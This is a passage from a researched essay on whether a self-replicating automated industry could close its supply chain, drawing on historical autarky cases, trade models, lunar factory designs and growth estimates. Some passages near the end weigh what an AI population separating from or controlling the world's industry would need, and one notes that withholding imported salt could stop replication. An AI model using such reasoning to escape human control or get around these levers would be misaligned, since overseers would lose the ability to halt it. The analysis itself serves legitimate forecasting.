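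Manufacturers around Philadelphia made more cloth, glass, soap, lead shot and chemicals. But nobody on the East Coast could easily start producing coffee, tea, sugar or spices, and goods of this sort had made up nearly half of imports. Even the gains in manufacturing are uncertain, because one index of industrial production shows almost no growth in the industries that competed with imports. That index, however, leaves out blacksmiths, household weavers and other small producers.

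Irwin estimates the cost by valuing the lost trade at embargo prices. In 1807 Americans had paid for $85 million of imports with $91 million of exports and shipping services. The embargo raised import prices by about 33% and lowered export prices by about 27%. At the new prices, the same imports would have been worth $113 million and the exports only $66 million, a difference of $47 million. Irwin subtracts about $14 million, mostly for tariffs on goods that still arrived and for people's ability to switch to other products. The remaining $33 million was about 5% of the country's gross national product.

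Japan was isolated for much longer. Its rulers severely restricted trade for over 200 years, then opened the country in the late 1850s under foreign pressure. *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade* (Bernhofen and Brown, 2005) calculates that Japan in the early 1850s would have needed extra income of at most 8 to 9% of gross domestic product (GDP) to afford what it could have consumed with trade.

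Both losses are small because most people in these economies farmed and used simple tools that local craftsmen could make. Bernhofen and Brown also based their estimate on trade before Japan began importing foreign production technology, so it leaves out Japan's later gains from foreign machines, which would matter most to a self-copying industry.

### A formula for the loss

Modern economies almost never stop trading completely, so economists use models to estimate what autarky would cost them. Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare, in *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains*, showed that several widely used models lead to the same formula:

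loss = 1 − *λ*^(1/*ε*).

Here *λ* is the share of a country's spending that goes to domestic goods, and *ε* measures how strongly trade responds to the cost of imports. If *ε* is 5, a 1% rise in that cost cuts spending on imports by about 5% relative to spending on domestic goods.

In these models, each small percentage rise in the domestic share lowers real income by that percentage divided by *ε*. If a country spends 93% of its money on domestic goods, autarky raises that share to 100%, an increase of about 7%. With an *ε* of 5, the country loses about 1.4% of its real income.

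The answer depends heavily on *ε*, which is hard to measure. Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2018), in *The US Gains from Trade*, consider values from 2 to 12. For the United States, with a domestic share of 92%, the formula gives a loss of 4.1% if *ε* is 2 and 0.7% if it is 12.

The simple formula treats all goods as equally replaceable, which hides the worst shortages. Suppose a country makes everything it uses in sectors that account for 90% of its spending, but only 30% of what it uses in the remaining sector. Its overall domestic share is 93%. Applying the formula to each sector and combining the results raises the estimated loss from 1.4% to 2.4%. If *ε* in the import-dependent sector is 1 instead of 5, because foreign versions are hard to replace, the loss is 11%. Levchenko and Zhang find that one-sector formulas understate the gains from trade most in countries where productivity varies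 widely between sectors.

Intermediate goods, the materials and parts that firms buy from one another, raise the loss again. A shortage of imported chemicals makes domestic plastic more expensive, which raises the price of domestic machines. If intermediate goods account for half of production costs, the one-sector formula becomes 1 − *λ*^(2/*ε*), which doubles the loss in the first example to about 2.9%.

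Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2013) applied these models to 40 countries in *Trade Theory with Numbers*. The average loss from losing trade was 4.4% with one sector, 15.3% with many sectors and about 27% with intermediate goods included. Their later review gives losses of 1.8%, 4.4% and 8.3%, respectively, for the United States, which trades little for its size.

Even the largest of these figures may not account for an input that has no substitute. The models assume that *ε* stays the same up to autarky, but buyers may find it easy to give up the first half of their imports and very hard to give up the last few per cent. If a country cannot make some necessary good at any price, the many-sector formula gives a loss of 100% of income. Real data rarely produce this result because they combine thousands of products into a few dozen sectors. A country may make most of its own electrical equipment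 and still import every advanced chip inside it.

The early American case suggests that the simple formula underestimates the losses from being cut off from trade. Imports were 12.5% of national product in 1807, so with an *ε* of 5 the formula predicts a loss of 2.6%. Irwin's estimate is nearly twice that, even though many imports still arrived during the embargo. One likely reason is that producers had only 14 months to adjust.

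All these figures measure what consumers lose, including goods such as coffee that a self-copying industry would not need. But the industry could not absorb a shortage of machine parts by consuming a little less, as a household can with consumer goods, so a shortage that costs a country 1% of its income could stop the industry from reproducing.

### German fuel and rubber from coal

Germany had plenty of coal but little oil and no rubber trees. In 1936 Hermann Göring announced that the country would become fully independent of foreign fuel within 18 months, according to *Fueling the Third Reich* (Krammer, 1978). Chemists already knew how to make liquid fuel from coal. Friedrich Bergius had found that coal turns into liquid fuel when it reacts with hydrogen at 400 to 600 °C and 200 to 700 times atmospheric pressure. In the Fischer-Tropsch process, steam breaks coal down into carbon monoxide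 and hydrogen, which then combine over a catalyst at about 200 °C and much lower pressure.

Stranges reports in *Germany's Synthetic Fuel Industry 1927-45* that German companies had built twelve hydrogenation plants and nine Fischer-Tropsch plants by 1945. Hydrogenation made good petrol for cars and aircraft. Fischer-Tropsch plants made good diesel, lubricating oil and wax, but their petrol was poor. The fuel could not compete with imported petrol, so the government guaranteed its makers a minimum price. By the end of 1936 it also taxed imported petrol at 271 Reichsmarks a ton, about 30 US cents a gallon.

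Synthetic fuel met about half of Germany's petroleum needs between 1940 and 1944, according to German History in Documents and Images. Panzerworld's *Yearly Production and Consumption* shows aviation fuel output rising from just under a million tons in 1940 to 1.9 million in 1943. Germany still imported oil, mainly from Romania, and took more from the countries it occupied.

The programme also relied on foreign knowledge. I.G. Farben, the chemical company that led it, had exchanged patents and technical information with Standard Oil of New Jersey since the 1920s. High-quality aviation fuel needed small amounts of lead tetraethyl, an additive that prevents engine knock. I.G. Farben said in 1944 that Germany could make the additive in wartime only because Americans had built plants there shortly before the war and shared all their experience. In the terms used for closure, Germany had imported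 information to end its need for imported matter.

The main synthetic rubber, Buna, was in some ways better than natural rubber. A 1939 newspaper article in Papers Past, *“Buna” Has Its Uses*, reported German makers' claim that Buna tyres resisted abrasion 30% better, but said the price prevented general use wherever natural rubber was available. Buna was also hard to process on machines designed for natural rubber, according to the Polymer Science Learning Center. Adding a softener helped, but it removed the improvement in wear. Switching to Buna therefore meant changing equipment further down the supply chain.

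Output of Buna rose from 22,000 tons in 1939 to about 120,000 in 1943, doubling roughly every 20 months. Schmelzing (2017), in *Did Raw Material Shortages Decide World War Two*, argues that the usual statistics understate how much other rubber Germany obtained. He also counts rubber that arrived by rail through the Soviet Union or by ship through French ports, stocks the army captured, and the output of factories in occupied countries.

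| Year | Buna made in Germany (tons) | Rubber from elsewhere (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 39,000 | 50,000 |
| 1941 | 71,000 | 84,000 |
| 1942 | 101,000 | 106,000 |
| 1943 | 119,000 | 70,000 |
| 1944 | 93,000 | 29,000 |

On these figures, 45% of the rubber came from outside Germany's own plants. That may be too high, because some of the French factories used German Buna and the total may count it twice. Still, Germany's synthetic rubber is the best-known example of replacing an import, and Germany depended on conquest and trade for much of its rubber supply. It also depended on forced labour. I.G. Farben used prisoners from Auschwitz to build another Buna plant. Thousands of them died, and the plant never produced any rubber.

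### North Korea and South Africa

North Korea has coal and limestone but no significant oil production, and little land suitable for cotton. It therefore makes clothing from vinalon, a synthetic fibre that the Korean chemist Ri Sung-gi helped to invent in Japan in 1939. An electric furnace turns coal and limestone into calcium carbide, which gives off acetylene when it reacts with water. Further reactions turn the acetylene into a polymer that can be spun into fibre. Vinalon is strong but stiff and hard to dye, and making it takes a lot of electricity. The main factory, in Hamhung, opened in 1961, stopped in the 1990s when power ran short, and restarted in 2010.

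North Korea never found a comparable replacement for oil. After the Soviet Union collapsed, it lost most of its cheap imports of fuel and spare parts. Fertiliser plants, irrigation pumps and tractors stopped, and floods made matters worse. The famine that followed killed at least several hundred thousand people. China still supplies crude oil through a pipeline, but since 2017 United Nations sanctions have capped these imports at 4 million barrels a year. South Korea, which has twice as many people, imports about a billion. Smugglers bring more fuel into the North by transferring it between ships at sea.

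North Korea's weapons industry, which gets priority over almost everything else, also depends on foreign parts. In 2024, investigators from Conflict Armament Research examined the remains of a North Korean missile that Russia had fired at Ukraine. They found more than 290 foreign electronic components, about three-quarters of them from US-based companies. Most of the components with readable dates were less than three years old.

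South Africa was richer and better supplied with equipment. Its state-founded company Sasol began making fuel from coal in 1955, using the Fischer-Tropsch process. Arab oil producers stopped selling to South Africa in 1973 because of apartheid, and Iran, by then its main supplier, stopped after its 1979 revolution. Sasol opened two much larger plants at Secunda in the early 1980s. Together, its plants met perhaps 30 to 40% of the country's demand for liquid fuel.

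Traders secretly sold South Africa most of the rest, at high prices. President P. W. Botha said in 1986 that the country had paid 22 billion rand more for oil between 1973 and 1984 than it normally would have. The embargo did not cover engineering. The German company Lurgi supplied technology for turning coal into gas, and the American company Fluor managed construction at Secunda. The plants still operate, but they emit more than 50 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, because turning coal into petrol uses a lot of energy and much of the coal's carbon does not end up in the fuel.

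### Russia since 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union and their allies banned exports of many chips, machine tools and aircraft parts. Russia produces its own food, fuel, steel and fertiliser, so the sanctions mainly tested whether it could still get precision goods.

Chinese suppliers replaced many of Russia's Western ones. China's share of Russia's imports of computer-controlled machine tools rose from 12% before the invasion of Ukraine to 57% by July 2023. The sealed bearings in Russian freight wagons had come largely from factories that Western companies owned or helped to run. When these companies left, some wagons stood idle for lack of bearings. Operators bought Chinese bearings or went back to an older type that needs more maintenance.

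Carmakers did without some parts for a time. In mid-2022, AvtoVAZ sold a version of its Lada Granta without airbags or anti-lock brakes. The car still worked but was more dangerous.

Airlines could not take such risks so easily, because most of their passengers flew on Boeing and Airbus aircraft. They took parts from grounded planes and bought others through intermediaries. Reuters found customs records showing that at least $1.2 billion of aircraft parts reached Russian airlines between May 2022 and June 2023. Russia also redesigned its MC-21 airliner to replace foreign engines, electronics and other systems. The new version first flew in April 2025, but it is nearly six tonnes heavier than the original and has a shorter range. By late summer, Russian manufacturers had delivered only one of the 15 airliners planned for 2025, according to Reuters.

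Russia is furthest behind in chips. In March 2025 a research centre near Moscow said it had completed the country's first lithography machine able to print features 350 nanometres wide. Leading chipmakers elsewhere reached that level in the mid-1990s. Russia's weapons therefore contain foreign chips. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said the 549 drones and missiles Russia fired in one night in October 2025 contained more than 100,000 foreign parts, or nearly 200 each. Many were ordinary commercial components, which are cheap, easy to conceal and available from thousands of dealers.

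### China's attempt to make everything

China has more people than Stross's upper bound of a billion and accounts for almost 30% of world manufacturing. In 2015 its government set a target of making 70% of the country's core components and basic materials at home by 2025. Chinese companies now lead the world in solar panels, batteries and many kinds of machinery, and other countries depend on them for rare-earth magnets.

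But China still relies on imports for some precision goods. Its C919 airliner uses engines from a joint venture between the American company GE and the French company Safran. In May 2025 the United States suspended exports of these engines, then allowed them again in July after trade talks. China also imported about $385 billion of chips in 2024, more than it spent on crude oil, although many went into products it then exported.

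The hardest gap to close is in lithography. China has never been able to buy the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light and come only from ASML. But in 2023 the Chinese chipmaker SMIC made an advanced phone processor on older ASML machines. It exposed some layers several times to print finer features, a method that takes longer and usually spoils more chips.

Chinese engineers have also tried to build their own extreme ultraviolet lithography machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had completed a prototype earlier that year. It filled nearly a whole factory floor and could generate extreme ultraviolet light, but had not yet made working chips. The team had taken parts from older ASML machines, and the government wanted working chips by 2028.

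China's difficulties in making advanced chips show that a large population, an enormous industrial base and ample money do not quickly fill the last gaps in a domestic supply chain. They do not show that making these chips requires more than a billion people. Chinese companies could buy foreign equipment for decades, so they had little reason to develop every kind themselves, and they are trying to catch up with a foreign supply chain that is still improving.

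### Why precision goods are different

In most of these cases, governments replaced bulk goods at high cost, while importers smuggled in precision goods and users went without the rest. Fuel, rubber and fibre come from a few processes that work on tonnes of material at a time. A country with coal can make them by a more expensive route that uses more energy and equipment. Precision goods require many specialised suppliers, so a country that tries to make the final product often finds that it also lacks a machine or material needed to make it.

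Countries cut off from trade have replaced some imports, but often only partly or after long delays. North Korea could not replace enough oil or fertiliser to avoid a famine, and Germany met only about half of its oil needs with synthetic fuel. Even China imports about 70% of its crude oil and most of its iron ore. The Soviet Union made its own microchips despite Western export controls, but many were copies of American designs, including Intel's 8080 processor, and they usually appeared years after the originals. It also bought what it could not make well. In the early 1980s, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine illegally sold it milling machines for shaping quieter submarine propellers.

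Smuggling explains part of the pattern. Chips are easier to smuggle than oil because a suitcase can hold enough of them for many missiles, while a tanker is hard to hide. When a government can get a part for a few million dollars in bribes and fees, it has little reason to spend billions on a plant to make it. We therefore cannot tell from these cases whether the countries could have made their own precision goods if nobody had smuggled any in. The Soviet example suggests that a determined country with a large economy could make many of them, but with lower quality and after a long delay.

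Human labour also made shortages easier to survive. North Korean farmers used oxen and hand tools when tractors stopped, and Russian mechanics could strip one aircraft to repair another. An automated industry could also improvise, and capable AI might do it better. But unlike people, its robot workers would need the chips, bearings and motors that these countries struggled to replace, so it would eventually lose them if a shortage of those parts continued.

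The ability to copy foreign designs should carry over more easily. An AI population on Earth would start with the world's patents, manuals and existing machines, as well as any skills that companies had taught it. That is a better position than China's, because no foreign company could withhold a design or refuse to service a machine. A separate industry on another planet could start with the same information, but it would still have to build the equipment.

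The comparison with countries cut off from trade is least useful for an AI population that controlled all the world's existing industry. It would lose human workers but no suppliers, since it would already control ASML's factories, the bearing works and the platinum mines. It would have to run and repair these plants, but not recreate them without access to the originals. The comparison is more useful for a smaller industry that tries to separate itself from the world economy. Such an industry could probably learn to make its own fuel, steel and plastics within a decade or two, but it would need a large stockpile of precision parts until it learned to make its own.

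## Could better design shrink the supply web?

An industry that cannot make enough precision parts can also try to redesign its products to use fewer of them. In 1943 American bombers damaged the factories at Schweinfurt that made about half of Germany's ball bearings. German engineers redesigned some equipment to use fewer ball bearings or to replace them with plain bearings, which have no balls, and weapons output kept rising into 1944. Stockpiles and Swedish imports helped too, but the episode suggests industry often uses a precision part because it is cheap, even when a cruder one would do.

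Cheap trade also lets today's products use a wide variety of materials. Steelmakers sell more than 3,500 grades of steel, and a mobile phone contains over 30 materials. An engineer who chooses a slightly better alloy pays only the difference in price, because somebody else already runs the plant that makes it. In a self-copying industry, the same choice might mean mining another ore and building another furnace, including all its parts.

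Design for closure means keeping the parts list short, even if the products are heavier, slower or less efficient. It can shrink both the initial list and the rounds of additions that follow. If standard parts halved an initial list of 1,000 types and lowered the average number of new types per part from 0.9 to 0.8, the final list would shrink from 10,000 to 2,500. The NASA team applied the same idea to chemical elements, cutting the number its lunar factory needed from 84 to 18.

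A very capable AI might shrink the supply web much further. Thousands of designers now choose their materials separately, whereas an AI could consider all those choices together and search for the smallest set of machines that can make one another. If it used only known processes, it could do most of this by calculation, because engineers have already measured what those processes need and how well they work. New processes could make the set even smaller, but someone would have to test them.

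### A factory based on motors and vacuum tubes

Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Ottawa, has spent about a decade applying design for closure to a lunar factory. In *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* (2016), he argued that the only way to achieve closure is to reduce the variety of materials, parts and processes.

The design relies on two basic components, the electric motor and the vacuum tube. Excavators, pumps, lathes and 3D printers are largely motors in different arrangements. Vacuum tubes, which control a stream of electrons released by hot metal, did the job of transistors in early computers. A motor can also spin a flywheel to store energy, and a device similar to a vacuum tube can turn heat into electricity.

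*Lunar Demandite* (Ellery, 2022) lists the materials needed for a complete spacecraft and the lunar minerals that could supply them. The list has about 20 entries, many of them different forms or alloys of the same few substances. Most of the substitutes perform worse than the usual materials.

| Purpose | Usual choice | Lunar substitute | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Copper | Aluminium | Needs a cross-section about 60% larger |
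| Motor magnets | Neodymium alloy | Aluminium-nickel-cobalt alloy | Stores about a half to a seventh of the magnetic energy |
| Cutting tools | Tungsten carbide | Aluminium oxide | More brittle |
| Solar power | Silicon cells | Heat-to-electricity tubes | About 10% efficient, compared with nearly 25% |
| Electronics | Transistors | Vacuum tubes | Much larger and hotter |

Some of these penalties are small. At 10% efficiency, the heat-to-electricity tubes would produce about 136 watts per square metre of sunlight collected, close to the 150 watts the NASA team expected from its solar cells. The tubes would need lenses or mirrors that follow the sun, but no high-purity silicon.

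The factory would get most of its metals using the FFC process, named after its inventors Fray, Farthing and Chen. A solid metal oxide sits in molten calcium chloride at about 950 °C, and an electric current pulls out the oxygen and leaves the metal. The same equipment can produce aluminium, silicon or titanium.

However, the process needs a lot of supporting chemistry. Most lunar minerals contain several metals, and Ellery notes that treating them directly would produce "mongrel alloys" of little use. The factory would therefore first use hydrochloric acid to separate aluminium and silicon oxides, and hydrogen to extract iron. It would extract nickel and cobalt from meteorite metal using carbon monoxide. The oxygen also eats away the graphite electrode. Based on the reaction's chemistry, producing a kilogram of aluminium uses about a third of a kilogram of carbon, as much as 2.7 tonnes of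 average lunar soil contains, so the factory would have to recover nearly all the carbon.

Ellery considers three to six months a conservative estimate for one replication. The estimate is based on the energy needed to extract metal (a one-megawatt supply could produce ten tonnes of aluminium in 40 days) and leaves out the time to shape and assemble the parts. At the speed of Darwin, the first RepRap model, a single printer would take 48 years to print ten tonnes of parts, and 100 printers would take about six months.

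### What the printed motor can do

In *Experiments in 3D Printing Electric Motors*, Ellery, Elaskri and colleagues (2025) describe the programme's most complete result so far. They printed the motor's rotor from plastic filled with iron particles, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory printed its magnets from neodymium alloy and nylon. The shaft, bearings and bolts were also plastic.

The coils were the hardest part. The researchers first tried printing them from plastic filled with copper, but these developed hot spots at 3.4 volts and would have melted at the 12 volts the motor needed. They then cut ribbons from copper foil with a hobby cutting machine and wound them round the rotor by hand. The ribbons had to be wide to avoid breaking, so only 17 turns fitted on each pole, compared with 95 turns of ordinary wire on an earlier rotor.

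The finished motor reached about 700 revolutions per minute without a load, and the researchers judged it too weak for practical use. To find out how much the coils limited its performance, they copied a commercial motor using printed magnets and a printed rotor but ordinary wire. The copy ran at 54% of the commercial motor's speed. Printed magnetic parts can therefore work fairly well, and a machine that draws wire would solve much of the remaining problem.

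The test is weaker evidence on whether a lunar factory could make motors, because copper, neodymium and the carbon in the plastic are scarce on the Moon. A lunar version would use aluminium wire, weaker magnets and different insulation, and a robot would have to assemble it. Carleton University also lists 2024 papers on extracting aluminium from artificial lunar soil and on printing a magnetron, a vacuum tube that produces microwaves. These are useful steps, but the programme has not yet shown a complete process from soil to a working motor.

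### Could vacuum tubes run the factory?

Ellery rejects chips because an advanced chip plant costs about $10 billion and uses around 30 complex processes, along with many chemicals that the Moon lacks. Vacuum tubes need only a few materials, mainly nickel, tungsten, glass and kovar, an iron-nickel-cobalt alloy. They can also last a long time, as shown by one BBC transmitter tube that worked for 232,592 hours, more than 26 years.

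The difficulty is that a computer needs thousands of tubes. Ellery's *Bootstrapping Neural Electronics from Lunar Resources for In-Situ Artificial Intelligence Applications* gives figures for ENIAC, the American computer completed in 1945. It had about 17,500 tubes, weighed 25 tonnes and used 150 kilowatts. Averaged over the whole machine, that is roughly 1.4 kilograms and 8.6 watts per tube. The 8051, a simple processor from 1980, has about 2,200 logic gates by Ellery's count. At two tubes per gate, a version built like ENIAC would weigh six tonnes and use 38 kilowatts. The NASA team's mining robot weighs 2.2 tonnes and uses 660 watts on average. Even if smaller tubes cut the processor's power use by a factor of ten, it would still use nearly six times as much power as the robot.

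A modern processor with 500 million gates, if built from vacuum tubes, would need a billion tubes, 1.4 million tonnes of equipment and 8.6 gigawatts of power. ENIAC lost a tube about every two days. At the same failure rate per tube, this computer would lose about 20 a minute.

Ellery agrees that ordinary computers made of tubes are impractical, and proposes analogue neural networks instead. Each artificial neuron would add up voltages, and a resistor would set the strength of each connection. A 3D printer would make a new circuit for each task. Ellery's team has used a two-neuron circuit to steer a small robot around obstacles, and has simulated a slightly larger one that can learn. The team had not printed such circuits when it reported the robot test.

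Neural networks probably would not save enough hardware. Ellery cites a theorem that they can replace logic circuits with fewer layers, but the theorem allows slightly more neurons than there were gates, so the change would save time but not parts. *Neural Computational Architectures from In-Situ Resources for Planetary Exploration* (Ellery, 2022) suggests the 302 neurons of a roundworm as a possible minimum for adaptive behaviour. Its neuron circuit contains four amplifiers. A common amplifier of the 1950s needed four triodes, the simplest tubes that can amplify, so an artificial worm brain would need about 4,800 triodes, slightly more than the simple processor.

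Modern AI is far beyond this scale. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion adjustable connections, so with one resistor for each it would need 2.5 million times as many resistors as ENIAC. The 2022 design also has fixed connections, so another computer would have to train the network first. A lunar factory could import the finished design from Earth, but it would then lack information closure. Tubes could control pumps, furnaces and simple vehicles, but they could not run the software needed to diagnose unfamiliar faults, let alone an AI population.

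Crude chips look like a better compromise. In 2021 Sam Zeloof, an American student, used second-hand equipment to make a chip with about 1,200 transistors in a garage. He bought the silicon wafers and chemicals, so the project did not achieve closure, but it shows that a chip plant need not cost $10 billion if the designer accepts 1970s performance. An 8051 made as a chip uses about a watt, so even a very inefficient chip plant might be worth including.

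In the Space.com article *Self-Replicating 3D Printers Could Build Moon Bases, Fight Global Warming*, Ellery said that electronics would probably take much longer to solve than motors. Yet *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) describes self-replication as a near-term capability. The calculations for tubes make that hard to believe unless the factory imports its chips.

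### When a simpler part needs a harder mine

Simplifying a component can make its materials harder to obtain. A factory could use vacuum tubes instead of chips, but the tubes need tungsten and kovar, an alloy that contains cobalt. Lunar soil contains about 370 parts per billion of tungsten, so producing a kilogram of tungsten would take 2,700 tonnes of soil. The cobalt in a kilogram of kovar would take almost five tonnes. Ellery therefore hopes to find buried metal from meteorites, which might require prospecting and drilling, but acknowledges that it may be too deep to reach.

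A designer can sometimes escape this problem, as with wire insulation. In 2016 Ellery proposed insulating wires with silicone plastic, which contains less carbon than most plastics. Making it takes five successive reactions, including one with a copper catalyst, and requires chlorine from imported salt. By 2022 Ellery thought the factory could do without plastics and insulate its wires with glass cloth. The cloth is less convenient, but using it removes a whole chemical plant from the list. The factory would still need imported salt to make hydrochloric acid. Ellery welcomes this dependence because people could stop replication by withholding the salt.

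Many of these choices would make less sense on Earth. Plain iron does not rust on the airless Moon, so Ellery can leave out stainless steel and zinc coatings. An industry on Earth would need some protection against rust, but it would have plenty of carbon, chlorine and water. Designers would therefore need a separate short list for each location.

Cruder machines can also slow growth. In the earlier example, the industry grows at 90% a year. If it needed twice as much equipment for the same output, and that equipment wore out twice as fast, growth would fall to 30% and the doubling time would lengthen from nine months to 2.3 years. Slower growth may be worthwhile for a small seed, which could add better machines later.

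### Why new processes need trials

A designer can calculate the size of an aluminium wire accurately, but will find it much harder to predict how a new process will behave with impure materials and worn equipment. *Lunar Demandite* leaves for later study how natural impurities would affect the metals and how alloys would behave without their usual additives. Ellery assumes, for example, that the magnets would still work without their usual 4% copper.

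Ellery's team found that printed motor rotors filled with plain iron ran faster than those filled with silicon steel, apparently because the iron rotors contained less metal and weighed about half as much. The team had expected silicon steel to do well because it is the standard material for motor cores.

Small defects also matter more in long processes. If a chip goes through 500 steps and each succeeds 99.9% of the time, 61% of chips survive. At 99% per step, fewer than 1% do. To be 95% confident that a step fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, engineers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. More laboratories can run these trials in parallel, but the total number needed stays the same.

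Parallel testing helps less with durability. Engineers often heat a material to age it faster, and as a rough rule, each extra 10 °C doubles the rate of aging. A test at 40 °C above the normal temperature would then simulate ten years in seven and a half months. This works only if heat speeds up the same kind of failure that would happen in normal use. A fast-growing industry can accept equipment that lasts only two years, and the same test would simulate two years in less than seven weeks.

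Titanium production shows how long a good idea can take to reach industrial use. Titanium ore is common, but the metal bonds so strongly to oxygen that smelters cannot produce it the way they produce iron. In the 1930s William Kroll developed a method that turns the ore into a chloride and then removes the chlorine with molten magnesium. Each batch takes days. Kroll expected electrolysis to replace his process within about 15 years, but nearly all titanium is still made with it.

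The FFC process was supposed to change this. Its inventors published it in 2000, and it works in the laboratory. *FFC Cambridge Process and Metallic 3D Printing for Deep In-Situ Resource Utilisation* (Ellery, Lowing and colleagues, 2017) proposed pairing it with metal printers on the Moon. Some of the co-authors worked for Metalysis, the company set up to commercialise the process. Metalysis became insolvent in 2019, and a new owner then took it over. One difficulty is that the last traces of oxygen leave the solid metal slowly. Ellery reports a purity above 99%, but commercially pure titanium can contain at most about 0.4% oxygen, and more makes it brittle.

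The titanium example shows that a sound principle and a working laboratory cell do not establish what a full-scale plant would cost or how well it would run. It does not prove that such problems take decades to solve, because relatively few people worked on the alternatives and a new method had to compete with existing plants. A self-copying industry could also use Kroll's method or avoid titanium altogether, as Ellery proposed in 2016.

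### How much can AI speed this up?

AI has already made some searches faster. In January 2025 Microsoft researchers described MatterGen, a model that proposes crystals with requested properties. They asked it for a material with a stiffness of 200 gigapascals. A laboratory made one of the proposed materials and measured 169. But a chemist pointed out that the compound had been known since 1972 and was in the model's training data.

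Later in 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) described CRESt, a system in which AI plans experiments and robots carry them out. In three months it explored more than 900 chemical recipes and ran 3,500 tests to find a cheaper fuel-cell catalyst. The best one gave 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. However, it contained eight elements, and design for closure requires recipes with few elements. The researchers were looking for performance at low cost, so this doesn't show that AI would fail to find simple recipes if that were the goal.

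AI can also improve a whole process. In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, reported that GPT-5 had cut the cost of making a protein outside living cells by 40%. The model designed more than 36,000 reaction mixtures over six rounds, and an automated laboratory tested them, though people still handled some of the reagents.

These results suggest that AI can choose better experiments and run far more of them. They involved small samples, so they provide little evidence about whether a plant could make tonnes of the same product for years. Suppose a new process takes four years of analysis and six years of building and testing. An AI that did all the analysis instantly would cut the total from ten years to six. To save more, it would also have to build pilot plants faster, test more versions at once or predict the plants' behaviour well enough to skip building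 some of them.

### Which reductions are realistic?

The best-supported reductions use processes that already work. Designers could standardise screws, bearings, motors and grades of steel, and replace copper with aluminium in most wiring. They would know most of the penalties in advance. Nobody has calculated how much these changes would shorten the complete parts list, but they could plausibly remove a large share of it.

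Better design could considerably reduce the minimum size of an automated economy. In the earlier example, 1,000 kinds of plant at $250 million each cost $250 billion. If better design removed half the kinds and made the remaining plants 50% more expensive, the total would fall to about $188 billion. If it removed nine-tenths of the kinds and doubled the cost of the rest, the total would fall to $50 billion. The first case seems plausible with known technology, but the second would probably need new processes.

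There is much less support for a factory that makes all its metals by one method, prints its own motors and runs on vacuum tubes. The metal-making method and printed motors may become practical with more work, but tubes use too much power and material to replace chips in advanced control systems. A simple, compact way to make modern chips would shorten the list the most. No known law of physics rules out such a method, and a much more capable AI might find one, but that is conjecture for now.

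## How fast could a fully automated industry double?

Von Neumann also worked out how fast an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. He published the method in 1937, about a decade before he turned to self-reproducing machines. An economy with only two goods is enough to show how it works.

### Steel and machines

Suppose the only goods are steel and machines. Making one machine a year takes half a tonne of steel and the full-time use of half a machine. Making a tonne of steel a year takes 0.4 machines, so the half-tonne ties up another 0.2. For every machine it makes per year, the industry needs a stock of

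0.5 + (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.7 machines.

If 0.7 machines make one new machine a year, the stock grows at a rate of 1/0.7, or 1.43 a year. It doubles in 0.693/1.43 years, just under six months. If a tenth of the machines wore out each year, the growth rate would fall to 1.33 a year.

The industry can grow this fast only if five-sevenths of its machines make machines and two-sevenths make steel. Suppose it has 100 machines and splits them evenly. The 50 in the machine shops can make 100 machines a year, which takes 50 tonnes of steel, but the other 50 machines produce 125 tonnes. The extra 75 tonnes go unused, and growth starts at 1.0 a year instead of 1.43.

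With hundreds of goods, tables replace the single numbers. Let *x* be the list of every industry's output. Table *A* gives the materials each industry uses up, *B* the equipment it needs, and *D* the equipment that wears out each year. If everything grows at the same rate *g*,

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*.

Output therefore has to cover materials, replacements and new equipment. The maximum growth rate *g* is the one at which output exactly covers all three and no industry's output is negative. The solution also gives the mix of industries that achieves this rate. For the United States, construction, machinery and metals dominate that mix.

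### The calculation for the United States

In *The AI industrial explosion*, Binder applies this method to American data from 2017. The input-output tables cover 398 industries. In separate government accounts, private equipment and buildings total about $27 trillion, and Binder adds about $7 trillion for the roads, water systems and public power stations that industry also uses.

The doubling time depends heavily on how many hours the equipment runs. If labour cost nothing, the maximum growth rate would be 0.61 a year at today's utilisation and 0.77 if plants worked at full capacity during their existing shifts. It would be 0.85 at emergency utilisation and 1.38 if every plant ran 168 hours a week, though furnaces have to cool and cutting tools need changing. Binder expects an automated economy to operate between emergency utilisation and the full 168 hours.

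Robots and computers also cost money. Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot does the work of about four full-time employees, mainly because it runs almost continuously. For computers, Binder uses Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that a thousand trillion calculations a second could match a human brain, although plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000. A server that costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, can do about 30 times as many. Because people work about 2,000 hours a year and a server can run all year, one server could replace about 130 people. It costs as much as those people together earn in 17 days.

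Including these costs lowers the growth rate at emergency utilisation from 0.85 to 0.788, Binder's central figure. At that rate the economy doubles in about 10.6 months and is 2.2 times as large after a year. If replacing labour cost ten times as much, the growth rate would be 0.46 and doubling would take 18 months.

This is many times faster than any economy grows today, mostly because today's economies put little of their output toward growth. Binder says Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Investing much more would be pointless now because there would be nobody to staff the extra factories. If factories could also make their own workers, investment could rise enormously.

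The result is not specific to the United States. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries, using less detailed tables and today's utilisation. Leaving out Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data are distorted, doubling times range from about a year in France to 21 months in Germany.

### Poorer ores, slow construction and consumption

Growth uses up the best ores first. Copper ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. Binder estimates that an economy ten times as large would mine ore containing 0.15% copper and need 3.3 times as much mining equipment per tonne of copper. Below about 0.1%, copper no longer forms separate mineral grains that a mill can pick out, and the energy needed to extract it rises at least a hundredfold.

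However, mines account for so little of the economy's equipment that growth would slow only slightly even if they needed much more of it. If copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed 20 times as much equipment, growth would fall only from 0.788 to 0.751. A fivefold increase for oil and gas would have a larger effect, cutting growth to 0.58. Binder calculates that the remaining oil could not supply an economy that had grown fivefold, so a rapidly growing economy would soon need other energy sources, which would slow its growth as already described.

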